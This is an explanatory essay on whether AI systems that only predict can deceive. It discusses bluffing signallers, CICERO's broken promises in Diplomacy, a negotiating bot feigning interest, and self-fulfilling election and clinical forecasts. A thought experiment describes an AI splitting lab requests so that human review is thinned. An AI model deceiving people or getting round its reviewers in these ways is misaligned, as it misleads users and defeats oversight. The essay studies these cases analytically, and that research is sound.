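# Whether systems that only predict human belief and behaviour can deceive

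## The deception argument and systems that only predict

A pure predictor is an AI system that only estimates what is true or what will happen, and has no preference about the outcome. A weather model is one example. The definition also nearly fits election forecasts, medical risk scores, and language models that continue a text as a human writer would, but these make predictions about people, and people read the output and act on it.

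The deception argument, which is common in AI safety research, holds that deception is a useful plan for a system that has an accurate model of other agents and a goal that depends on what they believe. The argument does not seem to apply to a system that models people but has no goal, and some researchers have proposed building advanced AI as a predictor partly for that reason. Whether such a system can deceive depends partly on the definition of deception, because philosophers, biologists and computer scientists use definitions that give different answers for the same system.

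### How the argument works

Suppose a system has a model of what certain people believe and how their beliefs change when they read or hear something, and it has a goal that depends on those beliefs. For example, a seller who wants a high price can get more if the buyer thinks there is another offer. Having a goal here means only that the system ranks outcomes and picks outputs that lead to the better-ranked ones. The system searches over possible outputs, using its model to predict what each would lead people to believe and do. In many situations, some output that creates a false belief will rank above every honest one, and a thorough enough search will find it.

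Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, analyse a simple game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It sees its own type, then defends or retreats. The target sees only that move and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

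A weak signaller that honestly retreats is attacked and gets a payoff of 1. If it defends, the target holds off and the signaller gets 2. Suspicion does not help the target, because when every signaller defends, nine in ten are strong, so holding off earns the target 0.9 on average and attacking earns it 0.1. The bluff is therefore stable even against a target that responds optimally. Without safeguards, the agent that Sahbane and colleagues trained on this game learned to bluff.

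Larger systems have done the same. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) describes CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance game Diplomacy and tried to make honest, partly by training it on a "truthful" subset of its data. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England against any such invasion. Another Meta team trained a negotiating system that learned to feign interest in items of no value to it, so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them up. Both systems were competing or bargaining with people whose beliefs affected the result, so these cases support the argument for systems with goals but don't show whether it holds for systems without them.

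A system may deceive without containing a part that deceives, which would rule out the obvious remedy of finding that part and training it away. Alignment researchers call this problem deep deceptiveness. In one thought experiment, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory with human staff. Its developers have trained it until an internal mechanism suppresses any thought about getting round them. The AI notices that long instructions bring long delays. Human review causes the delays, but the mechanism stops the AI from pursuing that thought.

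The system still has general techniques for problems it is stuck on. One is to translate the problem into an abstract graph with a goal state and search for a solution there. The graph includes a point for each reviewer and a number for how carefully that reviewer checks. The search returns a schedule in which the system sends a dozen small requests, waits for a particular weekday, and then sends the long one. No single step looks like deception, and the developers would not want to remove the technique, because it also solves routing problems and wins strategy games.

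The story is deliberately fanciful, but it illustrates that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the AI's situation, and that a general problem-solver gets better at exploiting such facts as it improves. Critics reply that if training also produced a strong and lasting desire to be honest, the system would use the same ability to find and remove hidden deception in its own plans. Defenders answer that it is easier to train a system to pursue a concrete task than to follow a broad, vague prohibition, so the system is more likely to adopt the task as a lasting goal and treat the prohibition as an obstacle. The disagreement depends on how rewards and penalties turn into goals, which people on both sides admit they don't understand well.

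### Removing the model or removing the goal

One way to block the argument is to deny the AI a detailed model of people. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out tasks and understands materials and machines very well but may model minds only in limited, approved ways. Such an AI would lack the detailed picture of its programmers that it would need to deceive or manipulate them. It would also avoid simulating people in so much detail that the simulations might have experiences.

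The restriction is severe. The AI would need a reliable way to notice when its reasoning drifted into modelling a person or anything that people partly affect. It could do little to help with research on minds, or with working out what people value. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, comments on the same page that the idea is so unlikely to become relevant that it can wait until more urgent questions run out. The proposal is of little use for forecasting human affairs. Approved, simple models might support a crude forecast of how people will vote, but much of any improvement would have to come from modelling voters better.

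A pure predictor has the model but not the goal. Training adjusts it until its estimates match what happens, and afterwards it reports its estimates. If nothing compares possible outputs by what readers would do after reading them, the search that finds deceptive plans does not happen. A second experiment by Sahbane and colleagues supports this on a very small scale. During training, they cut the link between the signaller's move and the target's decision. The signaller could then gain only by making the move that suited its type, and it learned to play honestly. In another game, where the signaller could score only by influencing the target's bet, the same change left it with nothing to learn. A predictor avoids this problem because it is scored on accuracy, so it can learn without influencing anyone's decision.

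Something that works like a goal could still arise in a system that only predicts. Where a forecast influences its own outcome, a predictor can score well by making the outcome easier to predict. Under the usual "proper" scoring rules, stating one's true belief scores best, but this is guaranteed only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Developers also often retrain a system on data from the period when people were using it, so the effects of earlier outputs shape later ones. A predictor of human speech may also reproduce the aims of the people it imitates, along with their lies. Finally, a company, a user or another program may generate many predictions and keep the ones whose effects it likes most. The outputs that reach readers then look much as if the predictor had a goal, although it has none.

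A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it is about. The reaction function gives the true probability of the event after the forecaster announces a given prediction. Suppose that announcing an 80 percent chance that a concert will sell out makes the true chance 60 percent, because some people rush to buy tickets and others give up. The forecast is then wrong as soon as people have read it. If announcing 40 percent makes the true chance 40 percent, then 40 percent is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after it is announced. Fixed points are also called self-fulfilling or self-consistent predictions. The chance might have been 20 percent if the forecaster had said nothing, so a forecast can be exactly right and still have doubled the chance of the event.

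### What counts as deception

The dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives reasons for thinking this too broad. By this definition, a white object that looks coloured under coloured light would count as deceiving people. Steffi would also deceive Paul if she told him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he thought she meant C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition therefore requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that they know or believe to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. A minority, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow that deception can be unintentional.

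Deception does not require a false statement. Pavel can deceive the distrustful Trofim by truthfully saying that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. According to Thomas Carson, the deceiver also does not need to believe that the claim is false. Someone who has no view about whether a bridge is safe deceives another person by persuading her that it is safe when it is dangerous. Carson still requires the speaker to cause the belief intentionally, which a pure predictor does not seem to do.

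Ward and co-authors turned the intent-based view into a formal definition for AI, which Sahbane and colleagues restate. It relies only on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. It intends an outcome, roughly, if a guarantee that the outcome would happen anyway would remove its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. One agent then deceives another about a proposition when all of these hold:

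- it intentionally causes the other's decision;
- the other has a false belief about the proposition;
- it does not itself believe the proposition.

In the attack game, a weak signaller would retreat and collect its extra point if it were certain it would not be attacked. It therefore defends with the intention of preventing an attack, so its bluff counts as deception.

The framework also defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A predictor that would output the same number however its readers reacted is not an agent by this definition. A predictor that accounts for their reactions is harder to classify, because the correct prediction would change if they reacted differently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) stays closer to ordinary language and defines deception by a language model as a deliberate effort to hide or invent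 facts so that someone believes something the model considers false. Applying this definition requires deciding what a model considers false and what it does deliberately, and both are disputed.

Biologists cannot define deception by intention, because insects and plants deceive too. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis 2019) defends the view that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. The benefit replaces intention in explaining why the receiver's error is not an accident, since a mechanism such as natural selection keeps the misleading signal in use because it benefits the sender.

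Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, argues that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, and that its function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it spread or persisted. A low-ranking monkey deceives the others if it gives a leopard alarm to keep a rival out of its group, but not if it gives the alarm because it mistook a bush for a leopard. Krstić extends the account to humans, who on this view can deceive without intending to.

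The biological accounts also require only a shift in probabilities, not an outright false belief, and it is not obvious which shifts should count. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it raises the probability of any state other than the true one. Suppose there are three equally likely types of animal, and two of them send the same signal. For a receiver of that signal, the probability of each of those two types rises from one third to one half. Skyrms's test counts the signal as misleading because the false type became more probable, even though the true type did too, by the same amount. Fallis and Lewis reject the test as too broad. It would also count an honest forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain as misleading if the forecast raised a reader's confidence in rain and the day stayed dry, though few people would call it that. A better standard for such forecasts is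 whether the reader ends up with a false belief about the chance, or about something the forecast led the reader to infer.

Park and colleagues define AI deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The system must induce these beliefs in a regular pattern that results from optimising for something besides truth, such as winning a game, pleasing users or imitating text, but it need not have beliefs or goals of its own. The definition therefore covers a model that repeats popular misconceptions because they are common in its training text, but not a predictor that optimises only for truth, however often it errs.

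Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, start from signalling theory too but compare the receiver's belief with the signaller's belief rather than with the facts. For deception, they also require the receiver to act reasonably on that belief and the action to bring the signaller an actual or potential gain. On their account, a language model that invents a reference because it lacks the real one has made an error. Such inventions count as deception if they become more likely the more they benefit the system, recur in similar situations and demonstrably cause readers' beliefs and actions.

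### One forecast, several verdicts

A chain of walk-in clinics might display a predicted waiting time on its website. The owner has two versions of the forecasting model, about equally accurate overall, but one underestimates waits on busy afternoons. It estimates 20 minutes, the website displays 20 minutes, and patients wait 40. The owner never examines the errors. After running each version for a month, the owner sees that the underestimating version brings in more patients, and keeps it.

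The forecast deceives under the dictionary definition. Under the traditional definition nobody deceives, because the model intends nothing and the owner does not know that the number is wrong. There is no deception under Ward and co-authors' definition either, because the model would print 20 minutes even if patients ignored it. For Fallis and Lewis, the forecast is deceptive if the owner counts as its sender, because it misleads patients and the owner profits from their mistake. It is also deceptive on Krstić's account and on Park and colleagues' account, because the error stays on the website through a process that selects for visits. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the forecast would not be deceptive if the model is the signaller, because patients believe exactly what the model estimates.

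If the owner instead chooses between the two versions by tossing a coin, patients still read the same number and wait the same 40 minutes. But the number is no longer there because it misleads them, so the verdicts that rested on selection no longer hold. Only the signalling definition becomes awkward to apply. Its wording still fits, because the owner gains from each patient's mistake, but the definition requires a gain because gains keep a signal in use, and here the gain doesn't do that.

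These disagreements come down to a few facts about the forecast, and it is possible to establish the facts without first settling what the word means. Three questions cover them:

1. Does the output differ from the system's own estimate?
2. Does the reader end up with a false belief?
3. Did the system, or the process that trained or uses it, select the output because of its effect on people?

For the clinics the answers are no, yes and yes, and the coin toss changes only the last.

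Comparing the output with the system's own estimate tests honesty rather than truthfulness. Park and colleagues call a model truthful if its outputs are true, and honest if they match its internal representations. A mismatch shows that something other than prediction shaped the output, but a match does not rule out deception, as Pavel's accurate remark about Pinsk shows. The question about the reader identifies misleading outputs, whatever produced them, but cannot by itself distinguish deception from a mistake.

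An example in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) best shows why we should ask about selection. A machine tosses two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and conceal the trade. An observer judging by behaviour alone would call this deceit, but nothing in the machine selects concealment for its misleading effect.

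Selection can also happen outside the system. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading out a misleading script that somebody else wrote. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. The question about selection therefore applies to the training process and the system's users as well as the system itself.

Shkolnikov's test for deception in a trading model goes beyond counting false outputs and compares the model's tendency towards two falsehoods, denying a trade that took place and admitting one that did not. Only the denial protects the model's gains. A model that tends equally towards both may simply be unreliable, but a tendency towards only the denial is evidence that the benefit of misleading the user helped to produce the answer.

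## An election forecast that voters read

A published election forecast can affect the result because it reaches the people who vote, whereas predicting an eclipse does not affect the moon. Economists and sociologists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether public forecasts of social and economic events could be correct. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, thought they could not. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his argument, from a 1928 thesis, that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity of its own, which changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong.

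Correcting a forecast for people's reaction to it does not obviously help, because people then react to the corrected forecast, which needs another correction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) write in *Reflexive Prediction* that this endless regress first led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described the opposite danger in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He gave that name to a belief that is false at first but comes true because of how it makes people behave. He illustrated the idea with an invented bank run, but Biggs (2009) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that he mainly applied it to racial discrimination. Both kinds of reaction make a theory harder to test, because people's belief in a prediction can make a false one come true or a sound one fail.

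A bandwagon effect occurs when a poll or forecast moves voters towards the candidate it shows ahead, and an underdog effect occurs when it moves them towards the candidate it shows behind.

### When a public forecast can be right

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon answered him in a paper about bandwagon and underdog effects in elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect the outcome because the forecaster keeps them secret. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome varies continuously with the prediction, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

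For a single number, such as one candidate's share of the vote, a drawing is enough to prove this. In a square, the horizontal axis shows the share that the forecaster announces, from 0 to 100 percent, and the vertical axis shows the share that the candidate then gets. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the candidate cannot get less than 0 percent, and ends on or below it, because the candidate cannot get more than 100 percent. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. The proof for several numbers at once needs a more general result, Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

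Suppose that a candidate in a two-way race would get 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that there is a mild underdog effect:

share of the vote = 0.55 − 0.2 × (announced share − 0.5)

If the forecaster announces 55 percent, the candidate gets 54 percent. If the forecaster anticipates this and announces 54 percent, the candidate gets 54.2 percent. Announcing 54.2 percent yields 54.16 percent. This is Morgenstern's regress, but each correction is only a fifth as large as the one before, so the forecasts converge on 54 and one sixth percent. The forecaster can also find this fixed point directly by setting the announced share equal to the result and solving the equation. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's share by more than a point, the corrections would grow. The fixed point would still exist, but repeated correction would not reach it.

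To solve the equation, the forecaster has to know the reaction function. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this is demanding because the function depends on how far people believe the forecast. If voters in the example trust the forecaster only half as much as the forecaster assumes, the 0.2 becomes 0.1, and an announcement of 54.2 percent produces about 54.6 percent. The error is small here because the reaction is weak. The 1954 proofs show that a correct number exists, but a forecaster may never learn what it is.

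Critics have also objected to the assumption of continuity. Votes come in whole numbers, so the curve has steps, although in a large electorate they are too small to matter. A sudden change in behaviour is a more serious problem. Suppose a candidate gets 48 percent of the vote whenever the forecast is 50 percent or more, because supporters relax, and 52 percent whenever it is lower, because they rally. No single announced figure is then correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies there may be no statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

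Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the problem of jumps by letting the forecaster randomise and by judging accuracy over many cases. In the example with the jump, a forecaster could toss a coin before each of many similar elections and announce a figure either just under or just over 50 percent. The average result would then match the average forecast of 50 percent, although each forecast would miss by about two points. Perdomo proves that an efficient method can find predictors that pass a chosen set of tests of average accuracy, however abruptly people react. The method doesn't need to know the reaction function in advance, because it learns from what happens after each announcement. He also shows that a predictor can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so readers may learn very little from a forecast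 that comes true.

### Which number is honest

In the example without the jump, the forecaster could defend two numbers, because each correctly answers a different question. The candidate would get 55 percent if nobody published a forecast, and about 54.2 percent if the forecaster published that figure. The candidate would get 54 percent if the forecaster announced 55, but announcing 54 instead would change the result and make that forecast wrong.

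Readers of a page headed "Election forecast" presumably want to know the result. A system that understands how voters will react to the forecast and still prints 55 percent under that heading is giving readers a number that differs from its own estimate. They end up with a false belief, though only by a point. Printing "55 percent if nobody had seen this forecast" would be honest. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to questions of that form because the condition is false by the time anyone reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer doesn't describe the actual election.

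The case for 54.2 percent is therefore stronger, but to calculate it the forecaster must model how voters will respond to its own words, and a deceiver needs the same kind of model. Here an accurate forecaster has no choice about what to announce, because only one announcement comes true. But a bandwagon effect can be steep enough for the curve to meet the diagonal several times. Several announcements would then come true, and accuracy would no longer determine which number to print.

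In the example, a false forecast can make a candidate lose who would have won without one. If the forecaster announced 80 percent, the candidate would get 49 percent and lose. Under the example's rule, any candidate who would win without a forecast also wins when the forecaster announces the fixed point, the number that comes true.

### Whether voters follow the leader

Researchers disagree about how strong bandwagon and underdog effects are. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971), an experiment on elections where voters know little about the issues, found that poll numbers alone did not make people switch their votes. A later survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, found that voters were more likely to support a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, and found no underdog effect. *Disentangling the Factors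 Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, attributes the bandwagon effect to a mental shortcut and the underdog effect to concern about fairness. If both effects occur at once, they partly cancel, and a forecaster would need to know the balance between them.

A voting delay in Peru's 2026 presidential election provided evidence from real votes. On 12 April, voting materials failed to reach 13 polling places in southern Lima, and 55,261 registered voters had to wait until the next day. That evening, two polling firms published estimates of the result. Both put Keiko Fujimori first with about 16.5 percent, but they disagreed about who would come second and join her in the runoff. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compared the 13 places with 39 that had voted on time and had similar voters, judging by past results, age, education and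 other characteristics.

Support for Jorge Nieto, as a share of all registered voters, was 11.2 points higher in the places that voted late. Rafael López Aliaga gained 3.9 points. The smaller parties together lost 9.9 points, and Carlos Álvarez, who was last of the seven leading candidates in both estimates, lost 4.4. Fujimori's share did not change detectably, so voters did not simply rush to the leader. The pattern fits people switching from candidates who had little chance to an acceptable one who might still reach the runoff. The fit is not perfect, because one of the firms had Ricardo Belmont third and Nieto fifth, yet Belmont lost 2.8 points. News reports about Belmont's health may explain his losses.

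Gallardo and colleagues could not measure who had seen the estimates, and other conditions also changed overnight. Monday was a working day, the authorities had announced that affected voters could be exempt from the usual fine for not voting, and abstention was 5.8 points higher. Nieto's gain is too large for these changes to explain easily, since higher abstention would tend to lower every candidate's share, but the study cannot separate the effect of the estimates from that of partial official results and other news. The late voters were such a small part of the national electorate that their reaction could hardly make the published figures wrong, so someone who graded the pollsters only on national accuracy would not notice any votes the estimates had moved.

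### How readers misread a win probability

An accurate forecast can also leave readers with a false belief because of how it presents the result. Many election forecasts now give a candidate's chance of winning instead of, or as well as, the expected vote share, and the two numbers can look very different. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate with 52 percent in the polls and a standard error of 2 points. News reports used to call such a race a statistical tie, though the same polls give the candidate an 84 percent chance of winning the popular vote. This is because a tie is one standard error below the estimate, and 84 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point.

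In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people interpret the two formats. They showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a projection for an imaginary US Senate race, in which one candidate shared most of the participant's views. Some saw that candidate's expected vote share, which varied from 45 to 55 percent. Others saw the candidate's chance of winning, which varied from 13 to 87 percent, and a third group saw both.

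Participants who saw only the chance of winning were on average 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, of who would win than those who saw only the vote share. People who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6 percent of the vote, a landslide, while those who read the corresponding vote share, 55 percent, expected 56.5 percent. Some people mistook the probability for the vote share. Of those who saw only the probability, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within a point of it.

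The two formats in this experiment gave slightly different information. Half of the participants who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken at face value, a 55 percent share with that margin makes a win almost certain, not 87 percent likely. But showing the margin made no difference to people's answers, and Gelman describes experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, with nearly 3,000 participants, that found the same gap, including when the two forecasts were strictly equivalent. In one of their studies, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 presidential election estimated her vote share at 60.5 percent, while the underlying forecast was 52.6 percent.

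Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, replied to Westwood and colleagues that their participants were underconfident, not overconfident. The paper contains some evidence for this, although Gelman saw none. Participants who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning put the chance at only 69.9 percent. They also overestimated the margin. Vote shares misled people too, since those who read "55 percent" put the chance of winning at 59.6 percent. Neither format on its own gave most readers an accurate picture of the race.

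### From a misread forecast to a lost vote

A false belief about the margin could affect turnout because people are more likely to vote when they think their vote might matter. Westwood and colleagues start from a standard model in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting. A reader who expects a landslide has a lower P.

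The researchers tested this in a game with 1,171 people. Each player started with $15 and played five rounds on a randomly chosen team. Voting cost $1. A player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's projected vote share and its chance of winning. The researchers had drawn both numbers at random. Players voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50 percent in either direction. A 20-point move lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 40-point move by 6.9. The researchers detected no effect of the projected vote share, but that estimate was much less precise.

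The players seem to have relied on a rough impression of whether the contest was still open. They were not calculating their chance of casting the deciding vote. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if that chance was above a quarter. The chance falls quickly as a group grows, yet in follow-up experiments with groups of up to about 500, the reported size of the group made no difference.

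The step from the game to a real election is the weakest part of the argument. About 93 percent of participants in the survey experiment said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Urminsky and Shen combined four of their own studies, with 854 people, and found no significant effect on voting intentions. Westwood and colleagues reply that people can say they will vote without giving anything up, so only a test in which voting requires a sacrifice can reveal the effect. That is a fair defence of the game, but players have no party loyalty or sense of duty towards a team they joined a minute earlier. Gelman, who thinks win probabilities are a poor way to report polls, says he does not know whether they can swing an election.

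Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people vote less when the result seems settled. Americans who expect one presidential candidate to "win by quite a bit" are about 2.5 percent less likely to vote than those who expect a close race, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Voters learn much more from exit polls than from a forecast, so the 12-point drop is closer to an upper limit on a forecast's effect than to a typical effect.

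Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, players on leading and trailing teams reacted alike. Westwood and colleagues argue that the 2016 forecasts, which gave Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning, could still have hurt her because the people who followed forecasting sites leaned left. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Pennsylvania by 0.7, so a small imbalance in turnout would have been enough to change the result in those states, but no study has shown that there was one.

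### Effects that nobody intends

Forecasts of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa are a common example of predictions that may have helped prevent what they predicted. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by the following January if neither the response nor people's behaviour changed. The whole epidemic had fewer than 30,000 recorded cases. Alarming forecasts may have helped bring about the aid and changes in behaviour that contained the disease.

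The evidence for this is weak. There is no comparable epidemic without a forecast, aid was already growing, and people who saw neighbours fall ill had reason to change their behaviour whatever the models predicted. A projection that extends early growth can also be far too high without influencing anyone. The estimate explicitly assumed that nothing would change, so the low number of cases does not show that it was wrong. The 55 percent in the election example similarly assumed that nobody would react.

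The Ebola forecasters presumably hoped that people would act on the warning, but an election forecast can affect people even if nobody hopes it will. A pollster estimates a vote share, a program converts it into a probability, and a newspaper prints the probability. Even when each number exactly matches the estimate behind it, some readers picture a landslide, and some of those may stay at home. These readers end up with a false belief, but nobody has selected the number for its effect.

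That last answer can change even if nobody wants to mislead. Gelman complains that forecasters have an incentive to let their numbers jump around, because movement gives them news to report. If editors prefer win probabilities because a lopsided number attracts more readers, they are choosing the format for its effect on people. The misunderstanding and any fall in turnout would then be side effects of trying to attract readers, and the forecasting model would not have changed.

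## A medical risk score that helps cause the outcome it predicts

A medical prognosis can settle an outcome through one reader, the doctor who decides on treatment, whereas an election forecast can change a result only if many voters react to it. The effect is easiest to see in patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When the heart stops, the brain loses oxygen, and patients usually stay unconscious for a time even if doctors restart the heart. Over the next few days, doctors test reflexes, brain waves and blood to estimate the damage. If the prognosis is poor, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

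*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose doctors and family decide on good evidence to withdraw life support. The decision may well be humane, because further treatment could leave Hans alive in a condition he would have found unacceptable. But after his death nobody can learn whether the prognosis was right. Withdrawal of life support is the main cause of death in such patients after the first 24 hours. In the German patients studied in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors withdrew it from most or nearly all of those with a poor prognosis, and limited treatment early in about a third of those whose prognosis was indeterminate.

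### How 80 percent becomes 100 percent

Suppose a risk score flags 100 comatose patients as likely to die. With full care, 80 of them would die and 20 would survive. The doctors trust the score and withdraw care from all 100, and all 100 die. The score's precision, the share of flagged patients who die, would have been 80 percent with full care. It is 100 percent in the hospital's records only because the forecast led doctors to withdraw care from the 20 patients who would have survived.

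Other measures improve as well, including the false positive rate, which is the share of survivors whom the score flagged. Suppose the score does not flag another 100 patients, who all receive full care, and 90 of them survive. If everyone had received full care, 20 of the 110 survivors would have been flagged, a rate of 18 percent. After the withdrawals, none of the 90 survivors is flagged, so the rate is zero.

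Mertens and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome, as it did for the 20, and "operative" if it brings about an outcome that would have happened anyway, as it did for the 80. All 100 patients have the same record, a flag followed by a death. But doctors can see when a good prognosis was wrong, because they keep treating the patient.

### When a harmful model still looks accurate

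Withdrawing life support is an extreme case because it nearly always leads to death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that predictions can also be self-fulfilling when they guide treatments that only change the probability of an outcome.

In the formal setting, each patient either gets a treatment or does not, and has one of two outcomes. The model uses a yes-or-no feature that doctors had ignored, such as whether a tumour is growing fast. Before they had the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

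Accuracy here means discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients. The usual statistic is the AUC, the chance that a random patient who had the outcome received a higher score than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before.

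In one example, a hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

Some invented numbers show the effect on the AUC. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours, and doctors used to give them all radiotherapy. Sixty of those with slow tumours lived for six months, and so did 40 of those with fast tumours. Under the new policy, only those with slow tumours get radiotherapy. Sixty of them still survive, but only 20 of those with fast tumours do. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 although the model is the same. Its ranking looks better because the policy caused 20 more deaths among patients with fast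 tumours, which widened the survival gap between the groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors used to treat everyone, now treat only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment helps every group, the new policy does harm and the AUC does not fall. These conditions are fairly ordinary, and the result holds however accurate the model was on past data. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared when the treatment helped some groups and hurt others, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

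A helpful model can look less accurate for the same reason. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When staff respond with fluids and steroids, the blood pressure holds and the model seems to have overestimated the risk, so a hospital that judged it by accuracy might switch it off.

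One therefore cannot tell from a change in AUC whether a score does harm without also knowing what doctors did before. When doctors switch to treating only patients with a good prognosis, a rise in AUC means harm if they used to treat everyone and benefit if they used to treat no one. These rules hold only in the simple setting of the proofs. They do not apply directly to cardiac arrest care, where doctors were already withdrawing treatment from some patients before any particular score came into use.

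Calibration is a separate check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the patients it gives an 80 percent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment has not changed or it has no effect. A model that passes both checks has therefore not changed anyone's outcome, and is useless for deciding on treatment.

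If the score in the cardiac arrest example had given each flagged patient an 80 percent risk, a calibration check would have revealed a problem, because the score predicted 80 deaths and 100 patients died. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and a mismatch can have other causes, such as a change in the kind of patients the hospital admits. The usual remedy is to update the model with recent data, and the updated score would give patients like these a 100 percent risk.

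### What is wrong with a prophecy that comes true

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, identify four elements of a self-fulfilling prophecy:

1. Someone treats the prediction as credible.
2. Someone employs it, by acting on it or relying on it.
3. The situation it describes is sensitive to that use.
4. The predicted outcome occurs because of how the use affected the situation.

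In Hans's case, the doctors believe the prognosis and withdraw the life support his body depends on, and he dies. King and Mertens, unlike Merton, do not require the belief to be false at first, so their definition also covers the 80 patients who would have died anyway. They point out that a prediction can be credible for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as the forecaster's reputation or the lack of other forecasts.

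Most criticism of self-fulfilling prophecies concerns bad outcomes, but King and Mertens argue that there is a problem even when the outcome is harmless. These prophecies usually begin with what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something as independent of their work when their work influences it. It is then hard to hold anyone to account, because the forecaster was only trying to predict and the person who used the forecast was only preparing for what seemed likely. Doctors who withdraw life support need not make this mistake, since they know the patient will die as a result and can explain their choice.

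But they still face the other problem, which is that a self-fulfilling prophecy hides errors. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted areas, where the additional officers record more crime, so the predictions seem right. The other changes which officers go there but not how many, and notices within a month that something is wrong. In many organisations, the only practical way to test a forecasting system is to compare its predictions with outcomes, and a worthless system would pass that test in the first captain's precinct.

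### What the track record teaches doctors

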